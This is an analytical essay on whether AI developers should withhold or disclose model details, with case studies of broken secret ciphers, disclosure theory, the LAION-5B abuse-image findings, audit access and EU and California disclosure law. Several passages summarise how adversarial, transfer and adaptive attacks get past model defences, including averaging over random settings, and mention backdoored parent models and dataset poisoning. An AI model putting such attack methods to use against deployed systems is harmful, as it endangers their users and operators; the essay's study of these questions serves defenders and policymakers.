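*Security by Obscurity*, a reply by researchers at Princeton CITP to a legal scholar's paper on disclosure, gives two reasons for preferring secret keys to secret algorithms. First, keys are easy to vary across times and places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas algorithms are hard to vary. Second, if a computer generates the keys at random, the designer can calculate how much effort it takes to guess one, but nobody can calculate how long an enemy will need to guess a design.

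For the smart card in the table, the Dutch research organisation TNO estimated that trying every key would take about nine hours on advanced equipment. A 128-bit key would take the same equipment 2⁸⁰ times as long, or more than 10²¹ years. A developer who withholds a model's architecture can't make a similar estimate of how long it will stay secret. It might be years, or an employee might mention it at a conference next week.

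### Two secret designs that outsiders recovered

The MIFARE Classic card is a well-documented example of what happens when a design stops being secret. NXP, formerly part of Philips, developed the card in the mid-1990s and kept its cipher, CRYPTO1, as a trade secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reports that about 200 million of the cards were in use by 2008. People used them to pay for journeys in London and the Netherlands and to open doors in offices, airports and military bases.

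In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher by slicing a chip and photographing it under a microscope, but they withheld some of the details. Three months later, Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University recovered the cipher without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that imitated a card, sent carefully chosen messages to card readers and recorded the replies.

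Another NXP product, the Hitag2 tag, used a similar cipher, and a description of that cipher was already on the internet. Garcia and colleagues also used this description to make educated guesses about CRYPTO1's structure, which they then tested by experiment. An attacker who studies a company's open model in order to attack its closed one hopes to learn about the closed model in the same way.

Once the cipher was known, researchers found flaws in it that made the nine-hour search unnecessary. The best attack needed one or two exchanges with a genuine reader and less than a second of computing to find the key, which an attacker could then use to copy a card. *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008) warned that in buildings where all the cards share one key, someone could copy an employee's card by bumping into them with a portable reader.

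Radboud University Nijmegen told the Dutch government about the flaw in NXP's chip on 7 March 2008 and told NXP two days later. In July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop the researchers from publishing their paper. The judge refused, citing freedom of expression and society's need to know about a product's shortcomings (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008). In the ruling, quoted by Silicon Semiconductor, the judge blamed NXP's losses on the making and selling of a flawed chip rather than on the paper.

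Replacing the Mifare Classic card took far longer than breaking it. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) reports that the card was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world seven years after it was broken. A building's owner can change a leaked key in an afternoon, but changing the cipher requires buying new cards and usually new readers.

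The second case is TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995 that police forces, railways and power companies use in many countries. Manufacturers could see its encryption algorithms only under a confidentiality agreement. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted the algorithms from a commercial radio (*All cops are broadcasting*, 2023). One of them, TEA1, took an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits before using it. That leaves about four billion possible keys, which an ordinary computer can try within minutes. ETSI, the body responsible for the standard, later published the algorithms.

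Secrecy did different damage in the two cases. Garcia and colleagues argue that obscure designs get less expert review and so contain more mistakes, which fits CRYPTO1. TEA1's short key, however, was deliberate, and secrecy hid it from buyers, who thought they had 80 bits of protection.

Two failures don't show that secret designs always fail, because people write papers about the designs they break, while those that stay secret leave little trace. Bruce Schneier's blog gives the example of the Chaocipher, a mechanical cipher invented in 1918. Nobody is publicly known to have worked it out before its method was revealed in 2010, though Schneier doesn't know how many people tried and says the cipher can't withstand analysis by computer. CRYPTO1 and TEA1 also stayed secret for more than a decade each, as far as the public knows. That gave their owners time, but hundreds of millions of cards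 and a great many radios were in use when the secrecy ended.

### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), which prompted the Princeton reply, opens with two slogans: computer scientists' "there is no security through obscurity" and a wartime poster's "loose lips sink ships." Swire argues that each is right in different circumstances, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

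| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Sometimes the best policy is to tell other defenders but not the public, as when banks warn each other about a new kind of fraud. Public disclosure does more good when a system has many users whom nobody can reach privately and no chain of command that could install better defences for them.

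How much attackers gain from disclosure depends largely on what they could learn by attacking. A hidden tripwire may catch the first intruder, but if that intruder escapes and tells others about it, they will step over it. Secrecy therefore works best when there are few attacks, when each attack teaches the attacker little, and when attackers don't share what they learn. Swire noted that much of computer security doesn't meet these conditions, because hackers can repeatedly attack a firewall, a mass-market program or an encryption algorithm with almost no effort.

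Critics also objected that anyone can run a program as many times as it takes to attack it. In an exchange quoted in *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), Swire replied that this isn't so when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. A closed AI model behind an interface is in this position, but whether that protects the model depends on how much access the interface gives.

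Defenders can also easily misjudge how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, thought that Swire had made this sound easier to estimate than it is, and Swire agreed that it is often hard. A defender who guesses too low will assume that a secret is safe for weeks when it isn't, and make bad decisions. For models, the experiments on inferring hidden details give some idea of how much attackers can learn: 100 queries were enough to identify an image classifier's family nine times in ten. But most developers have no such figure for their own system.

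The Princeton reply points out that the military often relies on secret plans because it has no choice. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the route. But the route has one advantage over CRYPTO1, because the navy can choose a new route for each voyage.

### Public interfaces and rarely exposed models

Swire's conditions give different answers for different models.

| | Public model interface | Military image recogniser | Fraud model for card payments |
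|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Thousands per user | Few | Many, but each one uses up a stolen card |
| What an attempt reveals | The answer, sometimes with scores | Often nothing | Whether the payment went through |
| Sharing between attackers | Easy | Within one country's forces | Easy, and criminals can sell what works |

The public interface fails in every respect, and an attacker can also practise on open models. Withholding the architecture would only briefly slow such an attacker.

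A military system that identifies vehicles from the air meets the conditions much better. An enemy who paints a tank in a confusing pattern gets few chances to test it and may never learn whether it worked, so a better surrogate could help a lot. But if the model runs on equipment that goes into battle, the enemy may capture a copy, which is the risk Kerckhoffs described. They would then have the weights as well as the design.

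When a fraud model approves card payments in real time, a thief learns immediately whether each attempt succeeded. An insurer might use a model to flag suspicious claims for a human to investigate weeks later, without telling claimants what raised suspicion. Claimants would learn much less from each attempt, so the insurer has a better case for keeping the model's design secret. But twenty fraudsters who make one claim each and share their results can learn about as much as one who makes twenty.

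### When openness helps both sides equally

Swire treats the help to attackers and the help to defenders as two separate quantities. Ross Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, showed that they can cancel out. Suppose that a large program contains many flaws, and that someone using it for an hour comes across flaw *i* with a small probability *pᵢ*. Testers remove every flaw they find. After *t* hours of testing, flaw *i* is still there with probability of about e^(−*pᵢt*), so an attacker who then starts looking will find flaws at the rate

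$$R = \sum_i p_i \, e^{-p_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where *K* is roughly constant. The approximation comes from research on software reliability and holds for large programs in which some flaws are much harder to find than others. Now suppose that publishing the design makes every flaw *c* times easier to find, for testers and attackers alike:

$$R = \sum_i c\,p_i \, e^{-c\,p_i t} \approx c \cdot \frac{K}{c\,t} = \frac{K}{t}$$

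The attacker's rate is the same as before. Attackers search more efficiently, but the testers have already removed more of the flaws.

Anderson presents this as a baseline for identifying what upsets the balance in practice. A vendor in a hurry to reach the market may skip testing, or may have little reason to fix the flaws outsiders report. If openness helps attackers but produces no extra repairs, the factor *c* disappears from the exponent and the rate becomes *cK*/*t*. With *c* equal to ten, attackers would find flaws ten times as fast. If the vendor shows the design only to testers, the rate falls to *K*/(*ct*).

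Disclosure can also give attackers a head start, because they can use a flaw on the day they learn of it, while defenders have to write a fix and get people to install it. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed software flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure sped up attacks. That evidence is about flaws, though, and a developer who names a model's architecture hasn't told attackers about any particular weakness.

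### Defences that hid the gradient

Machine learning has also had defences that worked until attackers learned about them. Many of these hid the gradient. For example, a classifier might round every pixel value to the nearest ten before processing the image. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 then changes nothing, so the computed gradient is zero and a standard attack makes no progress. But raising it to 106 changes the rounded value to 110. The model is as easy to fool as it was without the rounding, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient.

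*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient in some way, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) described attacks that got past all thirteen defences studied, although most of the defences' developers had tried to test against attackers who adapt. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) described attacks that bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

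These attackers knew how the defences worked. Many of the same defences had done well in their original tests, against attacks that did not take them into account, so a supporter of secrecy could argue that the developers should have kept them secret. The difference in results does suggest that knowing about a defence can help an attacker a great deal, perhaps far more than knowing how many layers the model has.

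Secrecy does not account for the whole difference, however. The original tests used fixed attacks that did not change after failing, whereas a real attacker can try something else. A transfer attack also avoids a hidden gradient, because the attacker computes the gradient on a surrogate without that defence. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues got past one such defence with a surrogate trained on the target's outputs.

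### Flaws that nobody can fully repair

Anderson's balance depends on repairing the flaws that testers find, which is where the comparison with software is weakest. A programmer who finds a missing check can add it, which removes the flaw from every updated copy. A developer who finds an adversarial example can train the model to label it correctly, but many similar inputs may still fool it. Adversarial training helps more, though it can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and may not protect against other attacks. Years of published work on defences have done more to improve how researchers test them than to produce models that are hard to fool.

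If repairs are rare, disclosure moves towards the case where the attackers' rate is *cK*/*t*, and the argument for secrecy is stronger than in ordinary software. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the lessons of cryptography apply to AI. But *c* may be close to one, since knowing the architecture added only a few points among common image classifiers. Defenders can also use knowledge of a flaw even when they can't repair it.

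In March 2008, the Radboud researchers knew of no technical countermeasure for the MIFARE Classic smart card, but they advised owners to keep cards in metal sleeves when not in use and to strengthen other checks at the door. Transport companies could also look for cloned cards in their central records. A company that learns its image filter is easy to fool can likewise add human review, limit what the filter decides alone, or buy a different filter, but it has little reason to do so if it believes the filter is sound.

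### What could serve as a key

To follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer needs a key: a small, random, replaceable secret without which attacks on the model fail. The model's weights, which most companies with closed models already keep secret, make a poor key. There may be billions of them, training determines them largely from the data, and replacing them means training again. An attacker with the wrong weights can also still succeed about a third of the time, as Katzir and Elovici found with networks that differed only in their starting weights.

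Another candidate is fresh randomness. The model might shift, resize or blur each input by a random amount that nobody can predict. An attacker can't steal a number that doesn't exist until the query arrives, but may not need it. If *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are random settings that the attacker generates at home, they can look for an altered image that does well on average:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L(x', y; r_j)$$

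Athalye and colleagues attacked randomised defences by searching for images that fool the model under most of its random settings. An image that works under nine settings in ten will usually work whichever one comes up. Randomness that is redrawn for each query can even help an attacker who is allowed to retry. If an image works under only 30% of the settings, sending it ten times gives a 97% chance that it works at least once, whereas without the randomness a failed image would fail every time.

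A fixed secret transformation avoids this last problem. Suppose the developer divides each image into blocks of four by four pixels, shuffles the sixteen pixels in every block into the same secret order, and trains the model on the shuffled images. There are about 21 trillion possible orders, so the secret order is a 44-bit key. The key is small and random, but replacing it requires retraining the model.

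The key to the pixel shuffle still falls short of a cipher's key, because an attacker can make changes that don't depend on it. If the attacker slightly brightens all sixteen pixels of a block by the same amount, the shuffled block brightens by that amount too, whatever the order. Experiments are needed to find out whether such changes are enough to fool the model, because this can't be inferred from the length of the key.

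Secret transformations were also part of the defence that held Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin's best-informed attacker to a 7.4% success rate. But some of the defence's strength came from rejecting images on which its classifiers disagreed, which doesn't require secrecy. Measuring how much the secrecy contributed would require testing the same system against an attacker who knows the transformations.

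### An extra layer or a false assurance

Purdue University's security centre CERIAS published a qualified defence of secrecy by someone who had helped to spread the slogan against it in the 1990s. The writer argues that secrecy provides some security because it increases the work an opponent has to do, and that it becomes a problem when owners learn of a flaw and try to protect themselves by suppressing the news indefinitely. But Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, held that secrecy usually adds only a false sense of security.

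A developer can test which of them is right about a particular model. Testers should get everything an attacker might eventually learn, including the architecture, the parent model and how any defence works, and should lack only what the developer treats as a key. If the model withstands their attacks, withholding those details from the public is an extra layer of defence, and losing it would do little harm. If the model withstands only testers who don't know the details, the developer is relying on secrecy. MITRE's catalogue of software flaws lists such reliance as a weakness. MITRE also advises organisations to limit what they publish about their AI systems, which is compatible with this as long as they don't treat withholding details as their main defence.

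Some developers will have to rely on secrecy because no known method makes their model hard to fool. Secrecy can then be a reasonable choice for the military recogniser or the insurer's claims model. The developer should still plan for a leak, for instance by keeping a second model with a different parent model ready to replace the first. Secrecy is more likely to mislead the owner of a model that anyone can query, because an owner who sees no successful attacks can't tell whether the model is strong or nobody has tried very hard to fool it.

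Companies also keep designs secret so that competitors can't copy them. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) treats this as a separate motive with its own advantages and drawbacks. A trade secret may be worth keeping even if it does nothing for security, as CRYPTO1 perhaps was for NXP. But customers who are told that a design is confidential for security reasons should ask how the system performed against testers who had seen the design.

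## What disclosure gives the public, and how it can be graded

The last premise in the case for withholding a detail is that disclosing it does more harm than good. The harm is the easier side to estimate. Suppose attackers make *n* attempts, each success does damage *c*, and keeping the detail secret would lower their success rate by *P*, the protection from secrecy. Publishing the detail then adds expected damage of

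$$H = nPc$$

Based on Oh and colleagues' figures, *P* for the family of an ordinary image classifier is about half a percentage point against an attacker who can query the target. If an image filter faces 10,000 attempts a year, naming its family would let through about 50 more bad images. Now suppose the filter is a lightly tuned copy of a public model, and that hiding the model's name lowers the attack success rate by 20 points (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it). Naming the model would let through 2,000 more bad images a year.

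The benefits of disclosure are harder to count because they go to many people and some come from unexpected discoveries. It helps to start by identifying who uses each detail.

### Who uses the details

Researchers need a model's architecture and size to reproduce published results. Without them, they can't tell whether a new training method worked or the developer simply trained a bigger model. Size also helps outsiders estimate how much computation went into training, which regulators use as a rough guide to what a model can do. For most language models, a common rule is

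$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little below 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A rounded size is good enough for this purpose, and a developer who publishes *C* itself doesn't have to reveal either *N* or *D*.

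Disclosing the architecture also helps outsiders test robustness. A tester who knows the design can train a copy and look for weaknesses in it without the developer's help. An attacker would do the same, but the tester can warn everyone who uses the design.

Information about training data has the most varied uses, including finding bias. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give the example of a system trained on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people. Someone who knows who those people were can guess which social biases to test for.

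Disclosing training data also helps the public check test scores. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 test questions correctly, but 20 of the questions also appeared in its training data. If it got all 20 right, it answered only 48 of the other 80 correctly, or 60%. Buyers who see only the score of 68 will overestimate the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and none adequately reported this overlap.

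Writers and artists want to know whether a developer used their work. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) notes that this is difficult to assess while developers say so little about their data. Wan and colleagues point out that the copyright lawsuits against developers discourage disclosure.

Knowing the name of the parent model matters when someone finds a flaw in it. If a public model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, every company that fine-tuned it needs to check its own version. Those companies' customers also need to check the versions they use, but they can't unless they know which model their supplier started from.

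### The illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to web images, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION released it publicly, and the developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of image generators, trained their models on parts of it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material.

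According to Fortune (2023), the investigation began by chance when a researcher read captions in a public dataset and suspected from the keywords that it contained such material. David Thiel of the Observatory heard about this in September and designed a way to search for the material.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied partly on PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep databases of fingerprints from known abuse images, so a computer can find matches without anyone looking at the pictures. Thiel also used exact file fingerprints, classifiers, and a search for images similar to those already identified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

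LAION had filtered the data before releasing it but missed these links. It withdrew the dataset and spent months checking it against 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, as well as those from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports removing 2,236 links, many of which probably no longer worked.

In the same dataset, Human Rights Watch separately found personal photographs of 362 Australian children, and others of Brazilian children, that the dataset's makers had scraped without the children's knowledge. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that LAION removed some of the photographs. LAION says it could confirm private information behind only some of the links Human Rights Watch sent, and that it removed all of those.

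Both findings depended on outsiders being able to read the list. Other developers collect images from the same web, and their private datasets may contain the same material, but outsiders can't run this search on them. Thiel scanned only LAION's dataset, so the result doesn't show that open datasets are worse than closed ones.

The fingerprint search started because a researcher who was free to browse the captions noticed something wrong. An auditor working in confidence could have run the same search inside a company, but only if someone had thought to commission it, and an audit with a fixed list of questions might never have included it.

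Openness also did harm here. Anyone who had downloaded the full set of images probably had illegal pictures on their disk. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean an open dataset, or stop people from sharing it, when no central body hosts the images. The published links also made possible the poisoning that Carlini and colleagues described. In early 2023, LAION responded to that research by computing a fingerprint of every image, and it later used those fingerprints to find the illegal ones.

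LAION objected to how it learned of the problem. It says it heard from journalists the day before publication, although the Observatory had known for weeks or months. In computer security, researchers normally tell the affected organisation and give it time to act before they publish.

The repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, is less open than the original, because users have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download it. People who still have the old list can clean their copies by deleting any links that are missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images, because LAION also removed about 65 million others that its filters rated as suspicious. Only about one deleted link in 29,000 matched the fingerprint of a known abuse image.

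### What auditors can't establish from outside

Audits can provide some of the same benefits without publication, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see. Besides black-box and white-box access, Casper and colleagues describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the results of internal tests. Security bodies advise developers not to publish most of these details.

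An auditor with only black-box access can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but can't show that there are none, because nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues describe several other limits:

- The auditor can't study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter placed after it.
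- The results depend on which inputs the auditor thought of trying, and a developer who knows the test can correct the answers to it while leaving the underlying flaw in place.
- Methods that explain a decision by changing the input and watching the output often fail to identify what caused the decision.
- The auditor learns little about how to repair a problem, beyond training the model on the examples that went wrong.

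For example, an auditor might want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. From outside, the auditor can only compare answers given to users who claim different views. With access to the model's internal representations, the auditor can check them for any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier can find one, that is much better evidence that the chatbot isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

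Training data and documentation also let auditors trace a problem to the decision that caused it. They save time too, because an auditor who wants to fine-tune a model as part of a test would otherwise need weeks to rediscover settings the developer already has.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits as a minimum, arguing that they carry less risk than deeper access, work for any type of model, and measure how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues don't dispute that such audits are useful, but they think rigorous audits need deeper access. Neither position requires a developer to publish anything, because the developer can share documents with auditors privately.

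Auditors can leak secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce this risk, which developers can combine. First, auditors can run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. This interface needs careful design, because some of the quantities an auditor might request would allow them to reconstruct the weights. Second, auditors can work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Third, they can sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do. A company's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

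### What developers disclose now

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known example of a developer withholding these details. It says that the model is a transformer trained on public and licensed data, but gives no further details about the architecture, size, hardware, training compute, training method or dataset. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as the reasons.

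This passage doesn't mention attackers, surrogate models or transfer, though people sometimes cite it as a security argument. "Safety implications" could refer to many things, including the risk that others would build equally capable models. OpenAI also said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, so it presented the decision as partly about who should see the details.

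Wan and colleagues show how common such withholding had become by 2025. Their index scores companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items about their main model. The table gives average scores for the groups of items closest to the details that matter in a transfer attack.

| Group of items | Average score | Examples of what companies withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | 31% | Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data |
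| Data properties, such as size and languages | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing |
| Compute | 26% | Only IBM and Writer gave the amount used in the final training run |
| Model information, such as architecture, size and parent models | 38% | Six companies disclosed nothing, including Google and OpenAI |

Five companies described their architecture in detail, and the scores imply that these were the same five that released their model's weights. Attackers already have white-box access to those models, so the description adds little risk. None of the eight companies that kept their weights private published a detailed architecture. The developers of the leading closed models were therefore already following the security bodies' advice on architecture, whatever their reasons.

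Seven companies named the models they derived theirs from. The index provides little evidence about the NCSC's example, though, because it covers companies that build large models, while the example concerns the much larger number of businesses that fine-tune models built by others.

The average total score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The recent fall probably exaggerates the decline in openness, because Wan and colleagues made some of the index's items stricter for 2025 and kept only nine of the 100 unchanged. Scores rose in 2024 because companies submitted their own reports that year and disclosed new information in them. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, half as many as in 2024.

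Some companies did disclose less about the same items over time. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data was one of the most poorly documented areas in all three editions, which changes in the scoring can't explain.

IBM scored 95, the highest total so far, and met every item on data and model information. A company can therefore disclose all of this and stay in business. IBM's example doesn't show that such disclosure is safe for everyone, because IBM also released its weights and nobody has compared attacks on its products before and after the disclosures.

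### What the law requires

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must contain. In slides explaining the template, the AI Office (2025), which supervises these models for the Commission, says the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. It should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of the provider's trade secrets. Providers can write it as a narrative and don't have to release the data.

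The technical documentation is a separate duty, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists alongside the public summary, a copyright policy and information for "downstream" companies that build on the model. Under the Act, providers give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process and the origin of the data. Authorities must keep it confidential to protect interests including trade secrets and public security.

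EU law thus requires graded disclosure. Developers must give the public a general account of the training data, and give customers and regulators a fuller description of the model. Article 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's architecture, so it conflicts with the security bodies' advice much less than it might seem to.

The duty to publish a summary has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission won't audit the content itself, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent experts.

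Compliance started slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, after an exhaustive search. In August, AI Accountability Lab criticised most summaries as too vague to act on and very hard to find, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The group has since found 80. It scores summaries against its own view of what the law requires, and the AI Office may accept less. If the group is right, many of these summaries probably give attackers nothing useful and the public very little.

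California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These topics include the datasets' sources or owners and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law doesn't require developers to disclose the model's architecture.

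The statute exempts systems whose only purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, systems whose only purpose is to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security, military or defence purposes that only federal bodies can use. All three depend on what the system is for, so the developer of an ordinary chatbot can't claim an exemption by arguing that a summary of its training data would help attackers.

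xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that training datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they aren't public, and that forcing companies to disclose them is unconstitutional. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). As Mondaq notes, this doesn't mean the court found the law constitutional.

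xAI has appealed. In a brief supporting the law, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems, and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, expects a ruling later in 2026. It adds that several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were already working to comply.

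Security plays a small part in these disputes. xAI's case is based on trade secrets, and the AI Office gives the same reason for limiting the detail in public summaries. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information, which may or may not include concern about transfer attacks. Both companies still disclosed how they protect their weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe such measures in the detail the index requires with little or no loss of security.

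### Ways to disclose part of a detail

Developers can adjust how much they reveal, to whom and when. A public summary requires the fewest resources and reaches everyone, including people the developer would not have thought to invite. It works best for questions with short answers. For example, a developer can publish the total training compute, or the share of test questions that appeared in the training data, without helping an attacker build a surrogate model. But readers have to trust the developer's figures, and a summary can be too general to be useful.

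Giving vetted researchers fuller access keeps some of the value of open browsing, because they can look for problems the developer didn't anticipate. LAION's gated release is a mild form of this. Stricter vetting protects the material better but excludes more people, and a developer that chooses its own researchers may turn away those most likely to criticise it. The details are also likely to leak eventually if hundreds of people have them. This option suits information that would help attackers moderately and that the developer could tolerate being leaked.

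A confidential audit can be the most thorough, since a small team can work with the actual data and weights. It is the best way to check for illegal images in a private dataset or to test a model against attackers who know everything about it. But because the public sees only the conclusions, Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access and methods they had. A finding of no problems is much weaker evidence if the auditors could only send queries. They also warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it.

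A developer might delay release, publishing a model's full design and parent only after replacing the model. How well this works depends on how quickly the information loses its value to attackers. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on continued training suggest that old details lose value, at least for one type of attack. The delay must last until the running system no longer resembles the old one. If the new model has the same parent, publishing the old model's parent exposes both models.

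Disclosure for reproducing results or for most historical research can wait a year or two, but a customer who needs to know about a flaw in the parent model, or a person being denied a loan by a biased system, can't wait that long. Delaying disclosure therefore makes more sense for architecture than for training data or the parent model's name.

### How far to go

Supporters of fuller openness can point out that the measured gains to attackers from disclosing architecture are mostly small among common image classifiers, and that attackers can often infer the design anyway. Every restricted option also lets a gatekeeper with its own interests decide who sees the information. Developers of closed models already publish so little that even modest disclosures would teach the public a lot. The LAION case also suggests that some flaws are found only because people with no official role are free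 to look.

Those who favour restraint can reply that publication is irreversible, as LAION found when it could no longer recall its dataset. If publication makes a model easier to attack, the victims may be users who had no say in the decision. Adversarial weaknesses are also hard to repair, so outside scrutiny may produce fewer fixes than its supporters expect. And many of the benefits don't require full publication, since a regulator checking a model's compute needs only one number and a customer tracing a flaw needs only one name.

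Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone can say in advance what outsiders will look for. When the question is known, such as whether a dataset contains a certain kind of image, an auditor can answer it with little risk. Chance discoveries require many people with different interests to examine the data, and no narrow form of disclosure fully replaces that. The case for openness is therefore stronger for data collected from the public web than for a hospital's scans, whose release would also expose patients.

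If keeping the parent model secret protects little, the developer might as well name it publicly. If secrecy protects more, as with the door camera, the developer can tell only regulators and customers under contract. Those customers could leak the name, but knowing it lets them act if the parent turns out to have a flaw.

The table applies this reasoning to each detail. The gains were measured on image classifiers and are percentage-point increases in attack success, except those for the dataset, which include drops in the target's accuracy.

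| Detail | Measured gain to attackers | Public benefit | Least revealing form that still delivers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | About 4 points if the attacker combines several families, but more than 50 if they use only a wrong one | Users and testers learn what type of system they are dealing with | The family's name, in public |
| Exact architecture and size | From under 1 to about 7 points among common convolutional networks, about 20 in one test on digits, and 38 in a test where shared pretrained weights may explain part of the gain | Reproducing results, estimating compute, testing robustness | Total compute and a rounded size in public, with the full design for vetted researchers and auditors, or for everyone after a delay |
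| Data sources | Not measured separately | Tracing copyright use and looking for bias | A public list of the main sources, with file fingerprints wherever the developer publishes links |
| The dataset itself | 4 to 11 points over a substitute collected from the web, and about 50 over 500 images when the attacker also gets many more queries | Finding illegal or private content, bias and overlap with tests | Overlap figures in public and a confidential audit for known problems, with gated access to web data for unexpected ones |
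| Parent model | Not measured against a skilled attacker who lacks the name, though one attack through a known parent succeeded 92.6% of the time | Tracing inherited flaws | The name, given to customers and regulators in confidence, or to everyone if outsiders can easily identify it |
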